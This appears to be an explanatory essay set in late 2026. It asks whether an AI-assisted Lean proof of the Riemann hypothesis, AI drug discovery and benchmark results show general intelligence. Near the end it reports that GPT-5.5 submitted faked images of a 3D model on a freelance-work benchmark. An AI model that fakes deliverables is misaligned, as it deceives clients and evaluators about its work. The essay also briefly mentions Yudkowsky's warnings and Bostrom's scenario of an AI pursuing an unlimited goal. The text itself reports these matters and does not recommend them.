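- **Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?** Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

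Aaronson worried about bugs in Lean on the day of the announcement, since earlier ones had made it possible to "prove" that 0 = 1. He still bet on the proof, because nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. The next day's checks addressed his worry.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent programs finished its check in less than 28 minutes. In a separate check, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the same program went through all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the theorems depend on and found no errors. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude to run their checks, but the checkers are ordinary programs whose results don't depend on who runs them.

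On November 25, Luke Sernau posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, written with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. Rubinstein's checks confirmed this proof too. The new proof is less than half a percent as long as the original, so most of the original's 17 million lines were unnecessary. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written argument was about 60,000 pages long, and that Alpöge later described the figure of 250,000 pages, which press reports often give, as a joke.

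On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it, and Masullo himself says it is far from ready. If he can repair it, he will have shown that a single person can prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### The other results of autumn 2026

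In September, OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to break down. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million. According to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026), OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours, but they built on earlier human research, and a dispute about credit followed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof, and they announced a stronger result on November 20, the same day as the Riemann proof.

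OpenAI's October 6 release contained hundreds of solutions to open problems. Williams counts 706 significant results, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts, and Quanta Magazine put the number at 377. The sources don't explain the difference, but how the models worked matters more here than the total. According to Torres, citing Quanta's coverage, most of the results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge spent months going back and forth with Claude.

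The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do without an expert's guidance, even though the Riemann hypothesis is more famous. OpenAI's list leaves out the failures, but a single lucky guess can't explain hundreds of successes in one day.

### Was the proof like Deep Blue's victory?

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus calls the result amazing and compares it to Deep Blue's win, which he describes as special-purpose brute force that didn't generalize to much else. He emphasizes how much the proof relied on Lean and Mathlib, to which hundreds or perhaps thousands of people have contributed over two million lines. These resources are of little use in biology, business or robotics.

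The comparison with Deep Blue is unconvincing for Claude, the part of the system that found the ideas. Deep Blue was built only for chess, whereas Claude is a language model with broad training that people also use to write letters and software. Lean can reject a wrong step, but it would not have come up with a chain of √X theta lifts. The proof's enormous length isn't a sign of brute force either, because Sernau's version proves the same theorems and is much shorter. Brute force might still have played a part in the search for the argument, depending on how many attempts failed before one succeeded, but the finished proof doesn't show that number.

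On the other hand, a broad system can solve a problem without needing its breadth, so its success doesn't show that the problem requires general intelligence. We could test this directly by training a model of similar power on mathematics and little else, then giving it the same problem and guidance. If it succeeded, the first premise of the argument from AI-completeness would be false, as it was for chess.

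The proof gives some evidence about which abilities it required. It combines distant parts of number theory, so wide knowledge within mathematics clearly helped. Nothing in it suggests that Claude also needed unrelated skills such as cooking or handling difficult clients. The mathematician who answered the essay in 2025 was right that this kind of research has more structure than chess, but that suggests a need for broad mathematical knowledge more than for skills outside mathematics.

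### Who solved it?

Marcus also argues that an AGI wouldn't have needed a person to guide the whole process. He quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, who said that Alpöge made all the right choices at the right time. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person involved.

This undermines the second premise, that "this system solved it". Alpöge and Claude solved it together, and Alpöge, being human, is a general intelligence. So the proof can't show that Claude is one, even if only a general intelligence could have found it. The proof also can't refute the claim that the problem is AI-complete.

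Needing expert guidance wouldn't mean that Claude isn't generally intelligent. Doctoral students need advisers, and nobody doubts their general intelligence for that reason. Marcus is also asking a machine to do alone what no person had managed, even with guidance. The October results show that AI often doesn't need an expert to solve an open problem. But Marcus is right that the proof doesn't establish AGI.

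Mathematicians have been arguing about credit for practical reasons too. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of them have signed since June 2026, states that credit and responsibility belong to humans. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, disagreed in the case of OpenAI's result on the Erdős conjecture, observing that the model used substantial mathematics by people but arguing that no person should get credit for the solution itself. OpenAI now signs its papers "OpenAI", Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still lists its researchers. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that, as of December 4, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to pay the prize for the Riemann hypothesis.

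David Holmes, who co-wrote the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has always combined several things, such as having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and answering questions. Considering them separately makes the Riemann case clearer.

| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Earlier ideas | Stepanov and many other mathematicians, and OpenAI's models |
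| Choosing the problem and the general approach | Alpöge |
| The length of the chain and much of the technical work | Claude |
| Translating the argument into Lean | Claude and Alpöge, using Mathlib |
| Checking | Computer programs, which mathematicians ran |
| Shortening | Sernau, his colleagues and Claude |
| Explaining | Unfinished |

Claude's contributions included the kind of insight people usually call mathematical creativity. Alpöge supplied much of the judgment about what to try, so the proof is weaker evidence that Claude has that judgment.

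It would be pointless to turn the table into percentages, because the person and the model both seem to have been necessary. Asking how much of the result is due to each is like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. As a student, Alpöge planned to tackle this problem decades later and began learning the tools he might need, but he didn't solve it without Claude. OpenAI's models got within 3/8 of the line without Alpöge. These comparisons aren't clean, because the models differ and Claude was probably improving all the time.

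The harness raises the same problem. Claude worked with Lean and Mathlib, and OpenAI used a group of agents for the Navier–Stokes problem. Burnell and colleagues would test an AI system together with its built-in tools, which would count the tools as part of the system but not Alpöge. This is sensible because a customer who buys access to Claude can also use Lean for free but can't get Alpöge's help. Claude, the tools and Alpöge still produced the proof together. To judge what the model adds, researchers could give the same problem and model to experts of different ability, or give the same expert an older model.

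### A proof that nobody understands

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede question whether there is a proof in the traditional sense. They argue that proofs have normally been intelligible and shareable, so a reader who follows one sees for themselves why the theorem is true. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because several programs accepted 17 million lines of code is instead relying on testimony.

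They are right about the current state of understanding. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." The short sketch in Alpöge's announcement hasn't helped much. One expert told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

But this is an objection to the proof as an explanation, not a reason to doubt the theorem. Mathematicians had a similar argument in 1976, when a computer checked the many cases in the proof that four colors are enough for any map. They came to accept this four-color theorem, though many still wanted a proof they could understand.

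The Riemann proof is also becoming easier to read. At one line per second for eight hours a day, the original would take about 590 days to read. The 76,000-line version would take 21 hours, although reading a line isn't the same as understanding it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of Claude and two other AI tools. As of November 22, the guide still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove. Aaronson expects people to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. If a proof must be intelligible, the argument may not count as a proof until then, although the theorem will have been equally certain throughout.

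Understanding matters for judging general intelligence, because explaining a result takes different skills from finding it. A human expert who had found this argument could answer questions about it at a blackboard. Claude's written version, which Alpöge decided not to publish, began by saying that a number other than 1/2 must be either greater or less than 1/2. A good mathematician would know that readers don't need to be told this. The model that suggested the √X lifts was apparently much worse at judging what its readers needed, which is closer to an everyday skill.

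### A warning named in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, took the proof far more seriously than Marcus did. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky calls the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. One could reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI solved earlier just happened to be easy for it, but people chose the Riemann hypothesis before seeing what AI could do.

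There is evidence that people did name it. Häggström recalls that in 2024 Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who later helped to check the proof, said he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that if it happened, mathematicians' jobs would be the least of our problems. Sutherland was talking about an AI that could prove the hypothesis, and he didn't mention an expert guiding it for months. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a less suitable example. Williams describes its scenario, in which an AI converts the solar system into computing hardware in order to prove the hypothesis. The scenario is a warning about giving a powerful machine an unlimited goal, not a claim that any machine able to find the proof must be dangerous.

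Naming a problem in advance prevents people from picking it to fit the results, but it doesn't show that solving the problem requires general intelligence. In 1979, Hofstadter predicted that only a generally intelligent program would be able to beat everyone at chess. Eighteen years later, Deep Blue beat Kasparov, though it could do nothing but play chess.

Forecasters had not expected the proof so soon. A few days earlier, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz cautions that many users don't update their old predictions, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested 2050. In a survey that Williams cites, forecasters with outstanding records gave a 10% chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.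 Claude itself estimated a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window, and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

One response is that the problem must have been easier than people thought. Nate Soares, who shares Yudkowsky's concerns, accepted this but replied that finding radically better AI algorithms might then be easier than people think too. The forecasts also give reason to distrust the label "AI-complete". Calling a problem AI-complete requires judging what kind of machine could solve it, and the people best placed to make a similar judgment about the Riemann hypothesis were wrong by years or decades.

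Most importantly, Yudkowsky expects the method to generalize and "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research. This is plausible because if a program can reliably check whether an attempt succeeded, a model can make thousands of attempts, and its developers can train it on the ones that worked. Häggström notes that AI also made tremendous progress over the past year in software engineering and cybersecurity, where a program often either works or doesn't.

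However, the more a system relied on a checker to solve the problem, the less its success tells us about tasks that have none. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the AI being good at everything, since a system that excelled only at testable tasks could still be dangerous. But judged by breadth, such a system would have a large gap. Williams suggests we could end up with AI models that solve the toughest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. A checker can test a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in under half an hour, as often as anyone likes. With a wedding, the guests may be too polite to say what went wrong, and the couple can't try again once they find out.

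## Is curing cancer the same kind of problem?

Curing cancer is more like planning a wedding than proving the Riemann hypothesis in that the result can't be checked automatically. No program can calculate from a molecule's structure whether it will cure a patient. Researchers have to give the drug to people and wait, and a patient who gets the wrong drug may not live long enough to try another.

A machine's failure to cure cancer by a certain date would be much weaker evidence about its intelligence than its failure to find a proof, though people who propose tests for AI often name the two problems together.

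### One statement and many diseases

The Riemann hypothesis is a single statement, but cancer is many diseases that doctors treat with different drugs. AACR's *FDA Approvals in Oncology* (2026) reports that from July to September alone, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved new treatments for breast, lung and pancreatic cancer, among others.

Even lung cancer is more than one problem. *The 5 Most Impactful Phase 3 Cancer Trial Results From September 2026* (Feldman, 2026) describes two trials of lung cancer drugs. Patients with untreated, advanced non-small-cell lung cancer survived a median of 30.8 months on ivonescimab, compared with 22.6 months on the established drug Keytruda. Patients whose small-cell lung cancer had come back survived a median of 18.5 months on risvutatug rezetecan, compared with 10.3 months without it.

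These are large improvements, but neither drug is a cure, since half of the patients on ivonescimab had died within about two and a half years. The results are also averages over groups, and some patients on the weaker drug will outlive some on the better one. It therefore takes a large trial to tell the drugs apart, whereas a proof checker can accept or reject a single proof.

Anyone who uses "curing cancer" as a test has to say which cancers count, how many patients must recover, and for how long. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, reproduces a post by Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company. Kirchuk thinks a realistic goal is to make advanced cancer a chronic disease that people live with, like HIV. An AI that achieved this would save a great many lives but could still fail a strict test that required a cure.

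### From target to approved drug

A new cancer drug usually goes through five steps.

1. **Target.** Researchers find something in the body, usually a protein, that keeps the disease going. In some breast cancers it is a mutated form of PI3Kα, a protein that helps control cell growth.
2. **Molecule.** Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target and leaves the rest of the body alone as far as possible. Relay Therapeutics developed zovegalisib to act selectively on the mutated forms of PI3Kα.
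3. **Laboratory and animal tests.** Researchers check whether the molecule does what they expect in living tissue and whether it is poisonous.
4. **Trials in people.** These have three phases, each usually larger than the one before.
5. **Approval.** The company sends its evidence to a regulator such as the FDA, which decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug.

Most drugs fail during the trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the FDA's figures for drugs of all kinds, and the last column below applies them to 1,000 drugs that enter phase 1.

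| Phase | Participants | Main question | Duration | Share that move on | Drugs left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% | 700 |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | 231 |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Is it better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% | 58 to 69 |

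Cancer drugs have a lower success rate in clinical trials, which McKenna (2026) puts at 4.1% in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. At that rate, 41 of the 1,000 would remain. McKenna also estimates that developing a cancer drug takes about 14 years and $1.2 billion.

### How much time would instant discovery save?

Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that drugs in general take 10 to 12 years to develop, and that the steps after discovery take up much of that time. Suppose the total is 12 years and discovery takes 4 of them. If AI made discovery instant, 8 years would remain, so the whole process would be only 1.5 times as fast.

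Working on many drugs at once doesn't shorten the wait either. If each candidate independently has a 4.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is more than 98% (1 − 0.959^100), but the first success would still take 8 years.

Some of this time can't be saved by thinking harder. To find out that patients on ivonescimab survive for a median of 30.8 months, researchers have to follow them for about that long. A better drug would make the wait longer, because patients would live longer. Researchers can use quicker measures, such as how soon a tumor starts growing again, but these don't always predict survival.

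Heads of AI companies have nevertheless made ambitious promises. In a November 2026 video for investors, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (Constantin 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). Demis Hassabis has spoken of curing all diseases within the next decade, according to Shrivastav. If testing takes 8 years after discovery, researchers would have to find nearly all the necessary drugs by the end of 2028 to meet Amodei's deadline.

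Germany's former health minister Karl Lauterbach called Amodei's timeline impossible, as did the medical researcher Eric Topol, who is otherwise very optimistic about AI in medicine. Dave Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, expects steady, incremental progress. In a post that Marcus reproduces, he wrote that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning that trials in people are the slowest step. Neither Amodei nor Ricks is neutral, because Amodei had shares to sell and Ricks has a business that AI companies would like to transform, but Ricks's interests don't determine whether he is right about trials.

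Governments could shorten the remaining 8 years by changing the rules, and AI can help with the trials too. McKenna reviews its use in designing trials, predicting their outcomes and building comparison groups from existing patient data. Anthropic's co-founders told investors that the company's work can cut the time it takes to write a clinical trial report from months to minutes. This is useful, but if the report took 3 of the remaining 96 months, 93 would be left.

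If an AI found a perfect drug for every kind of cancer in January 2027, the figures above imply that nobody could buy one until 2035. Until the first trial results came in, anyone judging the AI by cured patients could not tell it from one that had found nothing. A long wait for a cure is therefore weak evidence that an AI has low intelligence.

The share of an AI's drugs that work would be a better measure than the date of a cure. If a system understood cancer much better than people do, its drugs should fail much less often, and the difference would start to show in phase 2 trials, years before the last approvals.

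### AI-designed cancer drugs in late 2026

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, for cancer or anything else. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, and AIAIAI.FYI expects a decision on it in early 2027. Rentosertib, which treats scarring of the lungs, began phase 3 in September 2026. It has a strong claim to the label "AI-discovered" because, according to the paper on its phase 2 trial, generative AI supplied both the target and the molecule.

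Zovegalisib is one of the most advanced cancer drug candidates that might deserve the label. Relay Therapeutics (2025) reported that in an early trial, patients who took it with another drug went a median of 10.3 months before their breast cancer got worse. According to AdisInsight, a database of drugs in development, it is in phase 3, and in February 2026 the FDA gave it Breakthrough Therapy status, which is for promising drugs that treat serious diseases. Relay Therapeutics hopes to start another phase 3 trial in early 2027.

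It is doubtful that AI discovered zovegalisib in any strong sense. Relay Therapeutics describes its method as a combination of computational and experimental approaches, which would fit a lot of modern drug research. Even zasocitinib does not clearly count as AI-discovered. Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and its head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug".

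Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded within Google's parent company in 2021, has a stronger claim to designing its drugs with AI but is further from testing them in patients. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding in November, its cancer drugs had not yet entered human trials. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) notes that the company did not say which drug it would test first or when. The company had already moved its target for starting trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026).

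We don't yet know whether AI-designed drugs fail less often. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports that the few that have reached trials tend to do better than traditional drugs in phase 1, but that this advantage may not last. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so the hardest question, whether the drug works, is still open. Even if every AI-designed drug passed phase 1, the FDA's figures for the later phases imply that only 83 to 99 of every 1,000 entering trials would get through phase 3, compared with 58 to 69 of every 1,000 drugs now.

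### The Swedish mammography trial

The evidence for AI is stronger in finding cancer than in treating it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists examined every mammogram (breast X-ray). In the other, an AI system first estimated the risk from each mammogram, and one radiologist read the low-risk images while two read the high-risk ones. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

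| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 of 420 (80.5%) | 262 of 355 (73.8%) |
| Women without cancer who got a correct all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) |

In a trial of mammography screening, radiologists with AI found a larger share of the cancers without raising more false alarms. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) reports that, in an earlier analysis of the trial, the AI also reduced their reading work by 44%.

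The last row matters most for patients, because cancers that appear between screenings are often more aggressive. The trial doesn't establish that AI caused the 12% difference, although ecancer presents it as a reduction due to AI. The rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI was at most 20% worse on this measure, and they narrowly succeeded.

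The system is narrow, and the trial tested it with one type of mammography machine in one country, alongside fairly experienced radiologists. At least one radiologist still read every image. Medical evidence is also slow to gather. The first women joined in April 2021, and the full results came out in January 2026, because the researchers had to wait about two years to see which cancers the screening had missed, a wait that a more capable AI would not have shortened.

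### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known case of a narrow system with large effects on science. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone, and AlphaFold has now done this for more than 200 million proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for the work.

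AlphaFold did all this without being able to write a letter or keep a calendar. But it could learn from protein shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring, an advantage that much of cancer research lacks. Ricks describes the map of biology as "still largely a blank page".

Knowing a target's shape is also only the first step in making a drug. AlphaFold 3 went further by predicting how proteins fit with other molecules, including possible drugs. Isomorphic Labs' newer system, IsoDDE, also estimates how tightly a drug will bind to its target. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that on the hardest test cases, those least like its training data, IsoDDE correctly placed a small molecule about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3.

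These systems partly substitute for the automatic check that biology lacks. Chemists can try thousands of molecules on a computer and make only the most promising ones, much as Claude could test steps of a proof in Lean. But Lean's check is conclusive, while IsoDDE's predictions can be wrong, and even a molecule that binds perfectly may be useless if its target wasn't keeping the cancer alive. If someone built a simulation of the human body as reliable as Lean, curing cancer would become much more like proving a theorem.

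### Are specialized tools enough?

Isomorphic Labs is betting that specialized tools can do much of the work of drug discovery when human experts use them. Its president, Max Jaderberg, credits its progress to teams that combine machine learning researchers with "top-class drug hunters". Its partnership with the drug company MSD divides the work similarly. *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026) reports that MSD contributes its own research data, and AiSeek adds that MSD will also develop and sell any resulting drugs. Investors seem convinced. *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) reports that they gave Isomorphic the two largest sums in biotech in 2026.

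AlphaFold and the mammography trial support this view, but drug companies have also been disappointed. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, says that his company evaluated about 50 AI firms and that none independently produced a viable drug. He calls the forecasts of rapid cures "complete BS". His experience is a reason to doubt that tools can replace drug researchers, but Jaderberg doesn't claim that they can.

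Anthropic's founders come closest to the opposite view, that the whole effort needs a broad system. They expect AI to bring cures for major diseases "within reach" and describe drug companies using Anthropic's general-purpose models for everything from discovery to clinical trials, but they don't argue that specialized tools would fail. Isomorphic doesn't rely purely on narrow tools, since it combines its simulation models with AI agents that reason about biology.

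A better argument for breadth is the work that remains once there are plenty of promising molecules. Testing 1,000 candidates in phase 1 alone would take 20,000 to 100,000 volunteers, so someone has to choose which ones to test. The Cancer Letter's *The defining question of the next decade* (2026) argues that the important question is who decides which drug candidates move forward, and why, not how many AI can generate. Whoever decides has to weigh side effects against extra months of life, guess what regulators will accept, and judge whether enough patients will agree to take part. Someone also has to persuade hospitals to join and explain the risks to frightened people.

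At present, people do most of this. A cure from Isomorphic and MSD would show that the task takes a broad range of abilities, but people would have supplied much of that range. It would be a major achievement for AI, but it wouldn't make IsoDDE a general intelligence. An AI that ran the whole program, from choosing the target to talking to patients, would be much more like the company founder in Byrnes's description of AGI. It would have shown its breadth long before the FDA made a decision, and that evidence of breadth would be just as good if the drug then failed, as about 96% of cancer drugs do.

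## Do AI systems that excel at hard problems also have everyday skills?

If AI systems that excel at hard problems always had everyday skills too, the choice between the two standards would hardly matter. Any machine that could prove a famous conjecture could also plan a wedding, so people using either standard would call the same machines intelligent. It is natural to expect this of machines because people who excel at hard problems, such as mathematics professors, can usually also book a train and follow a film.

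### Why abilities go together in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Psychologists have since found that scores on almost all mental tests correlate positively, even tests as different as vocabulary, arithmetic, remembering strings of digits and rotating shapes in the mind. A correlation of 1 means that results on one test perfectly predict results on another, and 0 means that they don't help predict them.

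Factor analysis summarizes many such correlations at once. In its simplest form, it looks for the weighted total of all the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. Spearman called this general factor g. If there are n tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the best total captures this share of the differences:

(1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

With ten tests that correlate at 0.4 with each other, g captures 46% of the variation in scores. If the tests were uncorrelated, the share would be 10%, the same as a single test's. In real sets of mental tests, g usually captures 40 to 50%.

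The pattern is well established, but its cause is disputed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that general intelligence is a single capacity even in people. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thinks people have several more specific abilities.

A correlation of 0.4 also allows many exceptions. Suppose someone's mathematical ability is three standard deviations above average, a level about 1 person in 740 reaches. If scores follow a bell curve, our best guess for their score on another test is 1.2 standard deviations above average, but they still have about a 10% chance of scoring below average.

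So the main reason to trust a mathematician to book a train is that nearly every adult can, including those who are hopeless at mathematics. The correlation is at most a secondary reason. We already know that a person who proves a theorem grew up among other people and picked up ordinary skills that way, but a machine that proves one has no such background.

### Correlation among AI models

Language models show a similar pattern. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, and found positive correlations and a strong general factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) covered fewer models (29) but more tasks (27), and found that three factors explained the scores better than one. The three were reasoning, comprehension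 and basic language modeling. Both analyses predate the leading models of late 2026, and neither included work that takes a person days.

The explanation for the general factor is that developers train newer models with more computing power and more data, which improves almost all their skills. So even if models that are better at mathematics are usually better at office work, learning mathematics may not be the cause. Similarly, primary school children with bigger feet tend to know more words because they are older.

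A correlation also doesn't measure how well the models perform in absolute terms. If three models scored 20%, 60% and 100% on a mathematics test and 2%, 6% and 10% on a test of errands, the correlation would be 1, even though the best model would fail nine errands out of ten.

In 2026, GPT-5.6's score on one test was a poor predictor of its score on another from the same family of puzzles. The leaderboard on ARC Prize's *Results* page shows the OpenAI model at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. Two months later, GPT-6 scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2 and 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3.

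The correlation also depends on which systems are sampled. A sample of language models leaves out specialists such as Stockfish and AlphaFold, which excel at a hard problem but lack everyday skills. Including them would weaken the correlation. If the question is whether success at a hard problem implies everyday skills in any machine, the sample has to include these specialists because they are counterexamples.

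Even among the leading language models, the ranking depends on the subject. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

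### The scores of late 2026

Most of the Astra scores below come from OpenAI's September announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*. The Remote Labor Index scores and the newer score on Humanity's Last Exam come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November.

| Test | What the system has to do | GPT-6 Astra | Another score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 83.0% |
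| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | GPT-6.2: 100% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks on a computer | 72.6% | Claude Opus 5: 70.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | Claude Fable 5.2: 74.2% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 18.1% |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete real freelance projects | About 21% | Claude Fable 5.2: 41.3% |

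The percentages in the table are not on the same scale, so a lower one doesn't necessarily mean a weaker skill. A score can be low because the system is weak or because the test is hard. Scoring methods also differ. OSWorld gives partial credit, so 72.6% doesn't mean that Astra finished 72.6% of the tasks. OpenAI used only the part of OSWorld that works without an internet connection.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. One was Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score, which went from 87.8% to 78%.

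To find out whether a system lacks everyday skills, we need tests that compare it with people. ARC-AGI-3, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's tests using its own office work all make this comparison in some form.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is the successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. The system gets a simple game without instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning by trial and error. Of all the tests in the table, it comes closest to measuring the ability to learn.

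ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a human baseline drawn from tests of about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions needed by the players who completed it. Astra needed fewer actions than that on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could solve the games.

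Astra's notes help explain its efficiency. It turned each game into a compact set of rules and invented a shorthand for them. In one game, it used one short line of code-like text to write a plan to extend one mechanism, retract another and then shorten the first. In a separate setup where Astra could run programs, it wrote its own tools, including a maze solver for a game with guards and patrols.

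The two scores in the table come from different harnesses. In the standard one, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The other preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

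Astra did far better at the "none" effort setting with its earlier reasoning preserved than at maximum effort without it. Memory was a larger obstacle than reasoning, which fits Hendrycks and colleagues' diagnosis of amnesia in earlier models.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness, and that this harness is the fairest way to compare different companies' models. The other harness seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players don't forget their own thoughts between moves. ARC Prize's newer results put GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These scores probably reflect something like the other, more generous harness, since the same list gives GPT-6 its higher score.

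By this measure, leading models now learn simple games more efficiently than typical people. Under the breadth standard, this is real evidence of general intelligence, and a year earlier one could reasonably have doubted that it would come so soon. But every game in the test has fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize itself says the test doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it declined to call Astra an AGI.

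### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on work that clients have paid for. Xinzhiyuan's *AI打工大排行* (2026) ("The big ranking of AI workers") describes its 240 projects, which came from freelancers on Upwork and cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

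When the index came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, based on the 218 of 240 projects that the evaluators had finished when US export controls interrupted the test. It would have scored 14.6% if it had failed the other 22. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, more than 16 times the best score thirteen months earlier, though a client would still be dissatisfied with most of its projects.

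Part of the improvement came from the harness. For the July tests, the evaluators added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. The scores therefore reflect the harness and the budget as well as the model.

AI systems were much worse than people at judging the projects. They overrated the work of one model, GPT-5.5, by a factor of almost three. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software and looking at its shape.

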